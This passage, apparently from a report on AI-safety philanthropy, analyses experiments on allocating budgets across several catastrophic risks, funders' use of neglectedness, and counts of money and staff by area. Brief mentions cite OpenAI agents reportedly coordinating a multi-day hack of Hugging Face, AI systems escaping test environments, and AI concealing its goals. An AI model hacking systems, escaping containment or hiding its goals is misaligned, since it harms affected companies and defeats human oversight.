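| As the heuristic predicts | 6.3% |
| Best division | 7.5% |

The predicted division achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain, hardly more than equal shares would. The shortfall would differ with other numbers, but here the participants' sensitivity to addressability barely helps, because it leads them to shift money towards B when A needs it more.

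### Two attempts to help

Participants might have failed only because the ratio is awkward to calculate. In January 2024 the team gave the same 120 problems to new participants in two new wordings. The first group, with 797 people after exclusions, read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, rather than how much it would lower the chance of the disaster, as in the original wording. The second group, with 492 people, also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. In the example, that factor is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so ranking the risks by it gives the correct order.

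Neither wording helped. The weight on low survival was 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, both lower than in the original experiment, and the correlation with the best answers was 0.52 in both groups. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues report that mean allocations did not differ between wordings, but they could not have differed, because the three shares in every problem add up to 100 per cent and so always average a third. A regression designed for shares that add up to a fixed total found no significant effect of wording.

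The team suggests having decision-makers choose among complete plans for the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of comparing projects one by one. The team has not tested this. It would spare decision-makers the multiplication, but someone would still have to estimate s and a to write the labels, and those estimates are the main difficulty for misalignment, misuse and failures of governance.

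### Does the error matter when risks are small?

When Elga summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, objected to its example problem. The three disasters in the example had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, so the chance of surviving all three was 0.0774 per cent. Grilo thought that humanity's chance of surviving the near future was close to 100 per cent. In that case, he argued, a funder with constant returns should spend everything where a dollar removes the most risk.

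Elga agreed with Ord that the effect nearly vanishes when every risk is close to zero. Grilo replied that the risks need not be so small for this to happen. He calculated that if neither of two risks exceeds 10 per cent, the benefit of lowering both slightly is close to the sum of the two reductions.

In response, Elga compared equal small gains in the chance of surviving each of two risks. If the chance is 90 per cent for the first risk and 99 per cent for the second, the gain on the first adds 10 per cent more to overall survival than the gain on the second. If the chance for the first is 80 per cent, the gain on it adds about 24 per cent more. He accepted that the difference is modest for risks with survival chances above 90 per cent.

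Grilo's approximation is good enough for most donors comparing two routes, since even a 24 per cent advantage is small compared with a tenfold gap in funding. But he was talking about extinction, and many people who worry about AI also count a permanent loss of control that leaves humans alive, so their estimates are higher.

The worlds in the experiment are much more dangerous. The team drew s and a at random and kept only pairs that added up to less than 100 per cent. That rule alone gives an average chance of survival of about a third on each risk. Focusing mainly on addressability is a serious mistake when risks are that high, but it is nearly the right policy when they are all below 10 per cent. The participants' main remaining error would then be to spread the money too evenly.

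People can misjudge small risks too, especially if they face many of them. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played up to 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of ending the game and losing all the money they had earned. In each round, they could pay a small fixed sum to halve that chance, and could do so repeatedly. Halving a 10 per cent risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 2.5 per cent risk removes 1.25 for the same price. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy. Someone who simply added up the risks, rather than multiplying the chances of survival, could still see that the first payment removes four times as much risk in a 10 per cent round as in a 2.5 per cent round, so the error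 does not depend on the need to survive every round.

### The opposite error

Two of these findings suggest that people give too little to the most dangerous risk, but Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) found the reverse in *The Worst-First Heuristic*. Participants could win a bonus of up to a dollar if two independent requirements were both met. In a typical case, one requirement had a 20 per cent chance of being met and the other 40 per cent. By typing "ab" 45 times, a participant could raise the weaker chance from 20 to 25 per cent in one round, and the stronger from 40 to 50 per cent in another. Either improvement lifts the overall chance from 8 to 10 per cent, so both are worth the same effort. Participants accepted the work in 59 per cent of cases when it improved the weaker chance, and in 49 per cent when it improved the stronger.

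Participants still preferred to improve the weaker chance when the other improvement was up to 4 percentage points larger, and so more valuable. Lewis and colleagues think that people faced with several obstacles focus on the worst one and judge any action by its effect on that obstacle.

This conflicts with the results from Elga and colleagues at Princeton. Someone who cares mostly about addressability should prefer adding 10 points to the stronger chance over adding 5 to the weaker. The format may explain part of the difference. When participants can improve only one of two requirements, the weaker one is easy to notice and they cannot split the effort. With three risks, six numbers and a budget to divide, spreading the money is an easy way to avoid working out the best split. Attention may also matter, since people whom Lewis and colleagues excluded for inattention often leaned slightly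 towards the stronger chance. But both teams screened their participants, and no one has directly tested either explanation.

Two of the other experiments by Lewis and colleagues are relevant to the proposal to label complete plans. In one, participants saw how much each improvement would raise the overall chance of winning, and they still favoured the weaker requirement by about 5 percentage points. In another, 64 per cent chose to improve the weaker requirement when they had to pick one, but only 50 per cent did when the same choice appeared as two separate lotteries. Comparing whole outcomes therefore seems to help more than labelling each intervention. This is encouraging for the proposal, although choosing between two lotteries is much simpler than choosing among plans for a foundation's budget.

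### From survey answers to grants

Of these studies, an experiment by Lewis and colleagues comes closest to professional decisions. They asked 67 managers about a company developing a part for self-driving cars. The part needed both sensors and navigation software by a deadline. The managers read that one team would probably miss the deadline and that the other had roughly even odds of meeting it, and gave their own estimates of each chance. They then chose between two improvements that would help the company equally, and 87 per cent chose to help the team that was further behind. Professional experience evidently does not remove the bias, but these managers still knew exactly what each improvement would achieve.

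Unlike the participants, funders of AI safety have to estimate both the danger on each route and what a grant would do about it. Errors in those estimates could easily matter more than a mistake in combining them. Funders also have months to decide, with colleagues and spreadsheets to help, while the participants had a few minutes. Elga and colleagues want the experiment repeated with policymakers before anyone bases strong recommendations on it.

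The experiment assumes constant returns. If returns diminish instead, the best division is more even, so a split that counts as an error in the experiment may be sensible for a foundation.

The experiments also give no reason to correct a funder's judgement in one direction. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers may neglect less severe threats that are easier to reduce, while the Princeton results suggest that they may neglect the most severe ones. The donor with two routes should therefore write down a rough chance of surviving each and multiply the two numbers.

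## What funders and advisers say about neglectedness

Coefficient Giving's 2012, 2018 and current guides to choosing causes do not include multiplying the chances of surviving two routes to catastrophe. 80,000 Hours and the research organisation Rethink Priorities come closer, since both discuss how one group's work affects another's.

### How Coefficient Giving's criteria changed

Open Philanthropy's 2012 list of criteria favoured causes whose existing funders had achieved good results, but the organisation had dropped that criterion by 2018. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, lists importance, neglectedness and tractability as unranked criteria for finding causes that are strong on some combination of them. Staff preferred causes that got less attention from others, particularly major philanthropists. They also looked for gaps within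 a cause by considering several kinds of work on it.

Coefficient Giving now gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability. It still prefers neglected causes if all else is equal, and has found that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. But it will also work on a cause that isn't neglected. Its reasons come from experience:

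- Very large problems, even hard ones, can offer more good than the most tractable work on smaller problems.
- Tractability is hard to predict a few years ahead. Coefficient Giving supported the campaign for more housing in American cities early on, and the campaign has since won major reforms in New York and California.
- In a crowded but important field, donors who know it well can still find particular places where money makes a difference.

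These reasons do not include dependence between causes. Coefficient Giving comes closest when it remarks that a cause that looks intractable in its second year may become tractable by its fifth as circumstances shift. For AI, progress on another route could be one of those circumstances. Coefficient Giving treats such shifts as hard to foresee, but a funder that supports work on both routes can help bring them about.

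The new weights also need justification, because the three ratios give marginal value only if they are weighted equally. One reason to weight them unequally is that a funder measures some factors better than others. Suppose one cause looks ten times as tractable as another, but half the variation in such estimates, on a logarithmic scale, is error. The best guess is then that it is about three times as tractable, the same result as giving tractability half its usual weight. This reason fits Coefficient Giving's complaint about tractability.

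Extra weight on importance is harder to defend in the same way when routes are complements, because importance then depends on how safe the other routes are. In the earlier example, solving misalignment was worth one-ninth as much when the chance of surviving each of the other two routes was 0.3 instead of 0.9. An analyst who misses this and raises importance to the power 1.5 turns a ninefold error into a 27-fold one. Coefficient Giving does not describe its weights as exponents, so the 27-fold figure only illustrates the direction of the effect. The error would mostly affect comparisons with causes outside AI, because part of it cancels when two AI routes are compared.

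Coefficient Giving reviews each of its funds periodically. It says that a cause may have become crowded since the last review, or that new information may point to better opportunities elsewhere. When routes to catastrophe are complements, reviewers should also check whether other funders' progress on route A has made work on route B more valuable.

### Equalising returns across programmes

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) sets out the rule behind such decisions in more detail. Oehlsen was a managing director at Open Philanthropy. Her paper covers its spending on global health and wellbeing but not catastrophic risks, so it is only indirect evidence of how the organisation chooses between AI grants.

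The rule is to fund programmes until the next dollar would do the same amount of good in each, as Wiebe also advised. To compare programmes, Open Philanthropy converts their results into one unit, the benefit of giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000. A healthy year of life counts as 100,000 units. In 2021 the organisation set a bar of 1,000 units per dollar, so a health grant had to buy a healthy year for about $100 or less. Staff save the money if a grant falls below the bar, and lower the bar if they repeatedly can't find grants above it.

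Oehlsen treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as stand-ins for this calculation when a direct estimate is too difficult or too prone to error. Her measure of neglectedness includes the attention a problem gets now and is likely to get in future. It counts only spending through channels that Open Philanthropy might also fund, and usually leaves out private investment. For AI, this could exclude much of what companies spend on making their own systems safe, which would make a route to catastrophe look less protected than it is.

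Open Philanthropy corrects for one kind of dependence. Standard estimates of the harm from a disease assume that anyone saved from it will live to the longest life expectancy for their age. Open Philanthropy instead estimates how long they would live before dying of something else, which usually lowers the value of its health work. This correction applies the survival product to one person. Oehlsen notes that life expectancies differ much less than the costs of preventing a death, so in global health the correction rarely changes which programme ranks first. It could matter more for AI if the other routes are very dangerous.

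Her rule assumes diminishing returns, and the bar is simple to use when each programme's return depends only on its own budget, because staff can judge grants one at a time. If one programme's return depends on another's budget, staff have to estimate both returns at the budgets the whole plan would produce, because they can reject a good plan if they judge its grants singly. Suppose a good outcome requires success in two programmes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and every $10 million spent on a programme adds 10 percentage points to its chance. The bar is 2 points of overall success per $10 million.

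| Plan | Overall chance of success | Gain per $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | 1% | |
| $10 million to one programme | 2% | 1 point |
| $10 million to each | 4% | 1.5 points |
| $40 million to each | 25% | 3 points |

A first grant to either programme fails the test, and so do first grants to both, but the large plan passes easily. The example depends on constant returns within each programme. In the Cobb–Douglas case, a funder with a fixed budget who moves money step by step will reach the best division, provided staff recalculate both returns after each move. If they update only the programme whose budget has changed, they will miss the 41 per cent rise in the value of work on route B when someone else doubles the funding of route A.

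Oehlsen ends with her worries that the method overrates marginal changes, underrates transformation, and struggles to capture indirect effects. She does not mention that one programme's return may depend on another's budget. This matters little when choosing between malaria and lead poisoning, because the return on funding one hardly depends on the budget of the other.

### What 80,000 Hours provides for

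80,000 Hours advises counting spillovers as part of a problem's scale. This works when progress on one problem directly reduces another, as when a well-aligned AI system helps its users detect a planned biological attack. When the problems are complements, progress on misalignment can instead make work on misuse more valuable without making misuse any less likely.

If an analyst credits each problem with the extra gain from solving both, the scores add up to more than the total gain available. Suppose the chances of surviving misalignment and misuse are each 50 per cent, so the overall chance is 25 per cent. Solving either problem alone adds 25 percentage points and solving both adds 75, so 25 of those points come only from solving the two together. An analyst who credits those 25 points to each problem as a spillover gives each a scale of 50 points, for a total of 100 when only 75 are available.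 Scoring each problem as if the other danger did not exist would produce the same two scores.

80,000 Hours also tells analysts to make sure that scale and neglectedness refer to the same problem. If someone gave route B the scale of "AI catastrophe" but counted only B's $10 million, instead of the $110 million for both routes, B would look eleven times as neglected. The rule prevents that mistake, but analysts must still decide how broadly to define the problem. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could exploit this. With complements, a narrow definition can leave out work that the result depends on, while a broad one hides which part is short of money.

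The most promising advice is for groups to work out an ideal allocation, which 80,000 Hours calls the "portfolio approach". Its *Doing good together* contrasts this with "single-player" thinking, in which people choose the best action assuming that everyone else's actions are fixed. A donor thinking this way might see a charity with a funding gap of $100,000 and take full credit for filling it, although other donors would probably have filled it in time.

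The portfolio approach could handle complements fully, because it considers all the areas at once. But 80,000 Hours' explicit discussion of complementarity, in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, is about jobs. For example, a community needs the right ratio of people who run good events to people who advertise them, because neither group achieves anything without the other.

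A second example in the article has 30 people of each of two types. Each person can work directly on a problem, which costs $2, or earn money to pay those who do. A person of the first type produces 3 units of value in direct work or earns $4, and a person of the second type produces 1 unit or earns $2. If the second type earns and the first does the direct work, the community produces 90 units. If 20 people of the first type earn and the other 40 people do the direct work, the community produces 60.

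The same arithmetic would apply to technical research and governance, though 80,000 Hours does not extend it that far. 80,000 Hours says that comparative advantage matters only if other people respond to your choices, a condition that does not apply to complementarity between AI routes.

### How the current list divides AI risks

80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* begins with power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, followed by a group of emerging challenges. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), a repost from January, has the same order. The list therefore has separate entries for misalignment and the seizure of power by people. It splits misuse between engineered pandemics and an emerging challenge about new weapons made with AI, and places great power conflict lower down. An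 analyst who compared the budget of each entry would find misuse more neglected than if the list treated it as one problem.

80,000 Hours bases its ranking on a "world portfolio", the ideal division of resources over all social problems, and picks out the problems furthest from their ideal share, so the list would have to change completely if everyone followed its advice. The ideal share is a better starting point than a small budget alone, since it could reflect what is happening on other routes. But 80,000 Hours gives only two reasons for people to spread out across problems, diminishing returns and the value of learning about new areas. It also says it gives especially high priority to issues that might interact with AI risks, such as bioweapons, because one danger could make another worse. That is a reason to expect a higher risk from bioweapons, but it does little to show how work on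 one route changes the value of work on another.

80,000 Hours comes much closer to treating the routes as complements in its careers guide. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* argues that even if researchers completely solved alignment and control, humanity would still be in danger because people could use aligned AI to concentrate power. The guide then calls for putting alignment research into practice and preventing AI-made bioweapons, "all while maintaining some balance of power between major actors".

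That argument also casts doubt on the assumption that the routes are independent. If a ruler can rely on AI systems only when they are aligned, success on alignment may make a seizure of power more likely. If better alignment raises the chance of surviving misalignment from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of avoiding a permanent seizure of power from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes stays at 0.72. Work on power concentration then becomes more valuable, both because a seizure is more likely and because, if one is prevented, misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

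80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control and only tens on power concentration, a gap of ten to a hundred times, or two to four points on its scale. But it describes its top three problems as nearly tied, and says that a problem's urgency depends on scale multiplied by neglectedness and solvability. If this formula is taken literally, scale times solvability is ten to a hundred times lower for power concentration. The organisation may instead be tempering its scores with common sense, as it advises others to do. It does not publish separate estimates of the three factors with the ranking, so readers cannot tell whether dependence on the other routes is part of what offsets the greater neglectedness of power concentration.

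People who study power concentration disagree about what the danger is. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post by the writer of 80,000 Hours' article on the subject, describes some who fear a takeover by the head of an AI company, others who fear one by a head of state, and a third group who worry more about economic forces that empower a few people without anyone planning it. These dangers probably depend on alignment to different degrees, since obedient AI matters more to a would-be dictator's plans than to an impersonal economic trend. The writer offered the article as an interim overview, and any single score for the problem should be treated as provisional too.

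### Interaction in the Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 to divide donations among funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, partly because it was dissatisfied with scoring whole causes. In *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, Davis argues that people misapply neglectedness when they judge it for a cause instead of an intervention. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* adds that an intervention's funding should depend on its own merits, "independently of how others in the same category fare".

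This is a sensible warning against judging good projects by the average of their field, but taken literally, it assumes that interventions are separable. Dividing causes more finely makes that assumption less plausible, because a capability test and the regulator who would use it, once parts of one cause, may now count as two interventions.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model behind the fund allocates an imaginary budget in steps of $2 million, each going to the funds that score best under a mixture of moral and empirical views. A fund's cost-effectiveness then falls at a rate that depends on how much money it has received. Funding one recipient does not change the cost-effectiveness of any other, so the model cannot represent complements.

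It links causes only through the discount for AI catastrophe that the donor tool also uses. In the version Webster describes in *Cross-Cause Fund*, the discount applies only to causes other than AI, although by the same reasoning a high risk of an engineered pandemic should lower the value of work on misalignment.

The model also divides total extinction risk into shares for AI, biological and nuclear risks, and small changes in these shares can shift much of the allocation. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* gives this uncertainty as the reason for its lower confidence in the split among catastrophic-risk funds. When risks are large, shares can also overstate how much removing one risk would reduce the total. If two independent risks are each 50 per cent, the total is 75 per cent and each has a share of 37.5 percentage points, but removing one lowers the total by only 25 points.

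Rethink Priorities discusses interaction more openly than the other organisations and lists it as a limitation of its model. One funder's grant may attract another funder or drive one away, and nobody has good data on what the other funder would have done without the grant. Recipients can also affect each other, especially in AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's bad intervention could hurt the others' prospects. If ten groups each have an independent 95 per cent chance of avoiding such a mistake, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60 per cent.

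That example is about harm between recipients, and Rethink Priorities does not discuss the opposite case, in which a grant to one makes a grant to another more valuable. Adding these benefits to the whole model would take a lot of work, because ten funds form 45 pairs and nobody has the estimate each pair needs. A rough version for AI alone would be feasible, because the three AI routes form only three pairs.

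### Evidence from grants

Funders may not follow published methods exactly. The Cross-Cause Fund is easy to check because it applies its model's percentages directly. Webster reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. But that split assumes a budget of $200 million, and the whole round was only about a third of one $2 million step. Diminishing returns cannot justify spreading such a small sum, but disagreement between moral views might, and so might an expectation that much more money will follow.

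Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning fits its stated preference for neglected problems. Philanthropists were spending about $10–15 million a year on lead before Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would achieve less than a third as much as before.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants are harder to interpret. The website menu on its *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) lists risks from advanced AI and biosecurity as separate focus areas. Staff who handle both misalignment and AI governance can weigh them against each other without a published rule, but colleagues with a separate budget may handle AI-made pathogens.

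When another funder doubles spending on route A, a foundation's response could indicate whether it treats the routes as separable or as complements. If it treats them as separable and keeps its funding bar fixed, it should leave its grants to route B unchanged. If it treats them as complements, it should spend more on B and take the money from savings or causes outside AI. A shift from A to B within a fixed AI budget would fit either view. Coefficient Giving commits to each cause for several years, so the response could be slow to appear in its grants.

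## Counts of money and people across alignment, misuse and governance work

Nobody has published a count of money or staff for each route to AI catastrophe. The available counts mostly separate technical research from policy, governance and advocacy. Technical research covers both misuse and misalignment, since the same team may study whether an AI system has hidden goals and whether it will help design a weapon. A donor who wants budgets for routes A and B therefore has to estimate them from figures collected for other purposes.

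### Staff

The most detailed count of people, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. The 2022 figures were about 300 and 100, though some of the growth may come from a more complete list of organisations.

If returns are logarithmic and technical and non-technical work are otherwise alike, one more person in non-technical work would have done three times as much good as one more in technical work in 2022, but only 1.2 times as much in 2025. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that advantage fell from about one point to less than a fifth of a point. Headcounts therefore no longer give much reason to prefer either field.

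The person who made the count found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The count includes both overcounts and undercounts. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but an employee put the number at 18. It lists 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff and then 40. The non-technical list omits policy staff at Anthropic, and one reader thought the technical list missed many Chinese groups.

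Removing whole kinds of employer from the lists gives these totals:

| Who counts | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the lists | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| Without British, American and EU government bodies | 569 | 404 | 1.4 |
| Without Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 530 | 469 | 1.1 |
| All technical staff, but only advocacy groups on the other side | 620 | 79 | 7.8 |

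The ratio hardly changes until the last row, which counts only advocacy as "governance". A donor could accurately say either that the non-technical side is nearly as well staffed as the technical side, or that technical staff outnumber advocacy staff by almost eight to one.

Work on misuse is even harder to count from the lists. About 20 technical staff work at organisations in the AI security category, but the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, is listed under evaluations. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, is split among several other categories. Formation Research, with two staff, is the only organisation in the category for lock-in, the danger that one group or set of values becomes permanently entrenched. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' estimate that tens of people work on power concentration. However, 80,000 Hours'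 estimate of about 1,000 people for alignment and control is well above the 620 on a list that also includes misuse.

### Philanthropic grants

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and there are at least three figures for what it spent in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counts about $28 million for technical safety from the public list of grants, and notes that the funder's own figure was about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field) together. That wider total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026.

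The description of these totals does not mention policy, and the announcement gives no separate figure for policy spending. So outsiders cannot use the totals to compare technical and governance spending at the field's largest donor.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) totals the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds at $409 million for 2025. The fund devoted to AI accounts for $324 million of this, but Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for only part of its AI work, so the public list is evidently incomplete. In 2026 the list also left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

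Manifund, which runs a platform for public grant proposals, lists 13 funders whose entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own. Several of the 2026 figures are also guesses. The largest is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience by 1 November. Forecasts have also changed quickly. In July, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave an expected total of about $20 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint fund with several donors. By November the figure was $45 million.

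Even for a small funder, the total depends on what counts as AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants by each recipient's recent work. Of $34.2 million, it assigns about $29.4 million to AI, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million because some recipients do several kinds of work. Manifund's table counts the whole sum, rounded to $35 million, as AI safety.

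The best source for the split between technical and governance grants is older. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts technical safety at $24.6 million in 2023 and governance at $18.4 million, up from $0.4 million in 2018. The 2023 ratio of technical to governance funding, 1.3, happens to match the ratio of staff in 2025. But of the $764 million in individual grants that the dataset covers, $326 million falls under field-building. A field-building course that trains both engineers and policy staff guards against more than one route to catastrophe, and there is no obviously right way to divide its cost between them.

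*Announcing Trace* describes a larger database, with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and over 4,500 grants since 2003, compared with 79 grants in the *Genealogy* dataset. Users can break the money down by cause, but this would not settle how much each cause receives. Manifund (2026) warns on the database's website that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. The database also includes estimates for funders that do not report their grants. It has individual records for only 9 per cent of the estimated $47 million from one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

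Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity, which was $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, is the nearest thing to a budget for misuse. In both years it spent between five and six times as much on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. With logarithmic returns, that split would be right if the AI work were between five and six times as important, after adjusting for tractability. But the ratio is a poor guide to how Coefficient Giving weighs misuse against misalignment, because biosecurity also guards against natural pandemics and weapons made without AI, and some of the AI money pays for work against misuse.

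### Governments and investors

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset includes about $339 million from eight government programmes, led by $159 million for the UK institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency. Some of these sums are multi-year budgets that governments have announced but not yet spent, such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years.

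The conclusion looks doubtful now that Coefficient Giving has published its totals. The $351 million it reports for 2025 alone exceeds the dataset's total for all eight programmes. The dataset ends in June 2026, before that figure came out, and has no 2025 total for Coefficient Giving.

Governments may still provide more protection than their grants suggest. Institutes that test models before release pay their staff from annual budgets, which are not counted among the grants. The British institute's budget is about £50 million a year. The EU AI Office employs one in ten of the non-technical staff in the 2025 count, although the law it helps enforce covers much more than catastrophic risk.

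Misuse and security work looks better funded when venture capital is included. The *Genealogy* dataset keeps $268 million of investment in safety start-ups separate from grants, because investors expect a return. Four security companies received $218 million of it. Two of them, Lakera and Gray Swan, raised a combined $60 million but account for only six people in the staff count. A donor who included this capital would therefore see security as one of the better-funded areas, even though it looks tiny when measured by staff.

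A donor who looked only at grants would also greatly underestimate the effort going into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Individual grants in the dataset come to only about $1 million, but the staff lists have about 120 people at organisations in that category, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire, a start-up that raised $50 million from investors.

It is equally unclear what should count as governance work. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €13.6 million in awards since 2020 to public-interest groups in 27 countries. The fund's goal is for AI to serve people, society and the planet, which is much broader than preventing catastrophe, but some of its grantees may help build institutions that could restrain a dangerous developer.

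### Academic research and ordinary reliability work

An older estimate of academia's contribution to AI safety counted the academics in relevant fields and discounted their work by about 80 per cent, because most of them were not trying to prevent catastrophe. Even after the discount, academia seemed to contribute enough to make AI safety less neglected than its supporters claimed. The person who made the estimate later concluded that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

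The main dispute was over how much to discount academics' work. One critic thought that researchers focused on catastrophe did about 70 per cent of the useful work. If academics outnumbered them ten to one, each academic would contribute about 4 per cent as much as a focused researcher, a discount of 96 per cent. Another reader thought that not knowing about the danger might reduce the value of someone's research by 10 to 98 per cent. At those discounts, 5,000 academics would be equivalent to between 100 and 4,500 focused researchers. Adding them to a count of 600 would give a total of between 700 and 5,100.

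Companies now employ many more people in the field, as the estimate's author expected, so the estimate is mainly of historical interest. The same uncertainty applies to the companies' engineers. One participant in the discussion was installing AI models in hospital radiology departments. His team had to build further models to catch unusual scans and check that each image showed the right body part. Every company that sells AI has to solve such problems, and researchers may learn something from the work about controlling more capable systems. But they might learn little from a reliable scan-reading system about whether a future system will conceal its goals.

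Most causes get some indirect effort of this kind. It changes the ranking only if some causes get more of it than others, and commercial work probably does more to reduce misalignment than to improve governance. Companies need products that follow instructions, but have much less reason to fund work on laws that restrain them.

Within technical safety, debate and amplification are two methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. If either is enough, neglecting the other does little harm. Alignment and robustness, however, are complements, because a system with good goals can still fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. A large total for technical research could therefore hide a shortage in an area the rest depends on.

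### Matching spending to importance

Because analysts can draw the boundaries of a problem in so many ways, they can easily break 80,000 Hours' rule that importance and spending must refer to the same problem. Suppose that preventing all AI catastrophes would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points, 2 of which come from AI-made pathogens. Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophes, including $50 million on AI-made pathogens, and that doubling either budget would solve 1 per cent of the problem it covers.

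| Importance | Spending | Percentage points of risk removed per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All AI catastrophe | All AI catastrophe | 0.0001 |
| AI-made pathogens | AI-made pathogens | 0.0004 |
| All AI catastrophe | AI-made pathogens | 0.002 |
| AI-made pathogens | All AI catastrophe | 0.00002 |

The first two rows are consistent, and show that an extra dollar does four times as much good against pathogens as in the field as a whole. In the third row, the analyst credits $50 million of work with preventing every kind of AI catastrophe. This makes work against pathogens look five times better than it is, an error of 1.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. The last row makes the opposite mistake, and the same work looks twenty times worse than it is.

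The error often appears in the claim that companies invest billions in developing AI while hardly anyone works on AI safety. The danger here includes everything that could go wrong with AI, but the people counted are usually technical researchers who worry about catastrophe for fairly specific reasons. The count leaves out engineers who make products reliable, officials who draft regulations and members of the public who support them. Technical safety research may well be neglected, but this comparison does not show how neglected it is.

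The mistake is more tempting when the routes are complements. If a good future requires success on every route, supporters of each one can truthfully say that a good future depends on it. They may then divide the whole value of that future by their own small budget.

One safeguard is to describe what the extra money would buy. Doubling technical research would add about 600 people doing roughly what the present 600 do. An analyst can ask what the present 600 achieved last year, and whether the second half of the field's growth achieved as much as the first. It may be easier to imagine one more laboratory with 30 staff, as long as the estimate includes the cost of other laboratories that would fail.

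### When outside money replaces company money

Donors also have to consider how companies will respond to their funding. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. One writer argued in 2026 that a company will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there earns as much as another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a donor pays for work that the company would have funded, the company can spend less of its own money on safety.

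Suppose total spending on some kind of safety work reaches this balance at $100 million a year. If donors contribute $30 million, the company needs to pay only $70 million, and the total stays the same. Donors raise the total only if they give more than $100 million. In a milder case, where each donated dollar replaces 80 cents of company money, a $10 million grant adds only $2 million of work, a fifth of what an analyst who ignored the company's response would estimate.

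The writer described a similar mechanism across society. Visible accidents alarm companies and governments, which then spend more on safety. That leads to fewer accidents, less alarm and eventually less spending. The argument seemed more urgent after OpenAI agents, according to Coefficient Giving, coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If accidents prompt safety work, a donor who prevents small ones may delay the response to a larger danger. The writer even thought preventing them could be slightly harmful, since a serious but contained accident might lead to an international treaty.

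That last step is a gamble because it requires the accident to stay contained and governments to respond well. The argument about replacement is stronger, but only for work that companies would otherwise do. Companies have little commercial reason to fund research that may help only with much more capable systems, or methods for verifying treaty compliance. The writer also accepted that people who care about catastrophe may do better work than people who only need to satisfy a safety metric.

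Both mechanisms complicate the idea that the routes are complements. Technical success makes governance more valuable in the survival product, but if it also makes AI look safe, governments may put less effort into governance. The two kinds of work can then complement each other in their effects while one still draws effort away from the other.

The writer recommended policy advocacy and work on verifying treaties, and claimed that policy advocacy is much more underfunded than technical safety. The count of 79 staff at advocacy groups supports this claim, but it gives much less support to the same claim about governance as a whole. Advocacy may also provoke technology companies to spend more on lobbying. The writer replied that the extra lobbying would at least cost the companies money and would bring diminishing returns.

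Some of the gap may already be closing. Coefficient Giving has created a separate team for American AI policy under Caleb Watney, while Luke Muehlhauser's existing team concentrates on governance and international policy. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Before a model's release, inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or AI systems escaping from test environments. Astralis, a foundation that supports international cooperation on AI and governance in Europe, hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026. Donors who rely on the 2023 figure of $18.4 million for governance would overlook these developments.

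### From spending to protection

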